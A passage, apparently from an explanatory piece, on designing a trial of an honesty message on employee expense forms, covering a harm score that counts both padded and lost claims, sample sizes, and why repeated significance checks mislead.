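| No message | 20 | 3 | 26 |
| Message, first possible result | 15 | 4 | 23 |
| Message, second possible result | 15 | 7 | 29 |

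In both cases the message prevents a quarter of the padding. In the first, the score falls by 3 (interval about 0.9 to 5.1), and the company adopts the message. In the second, the score rises by 3 because so many more people lose money they are owed, and the company rejects the message. If the company had counted only padded claims, it would have adopted the message both times.

Counting lost claims also requires a larger trial. Detecting the fall in padding from 20% to 15% would require about 900 people per arm, but detecting the fall of 3 in the harm score requires about 4,400, so the plan has 4,500. Even 4,500 assumes an unusually good message. If the message reduced padding by only 1.4 points, the nudge units' average, and caused no lost claims, the trial would need about 20,000 people per arm.

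If the interval includes zero, the company leaves the form as it is. It shouldn't keep adding employees and rechecking until the result is significant, because repeated checks make a significant result much more likely to occur by chance. It can instead run a new, larger trial with its own plan. The company should also reject the message if the delayed outcome shows that employees padded later expenses enough to cancel the saving on meals. If the colleague's version does clearly better than the assistant's, the company can use it, provided the colleague is still willing to have their name on it.
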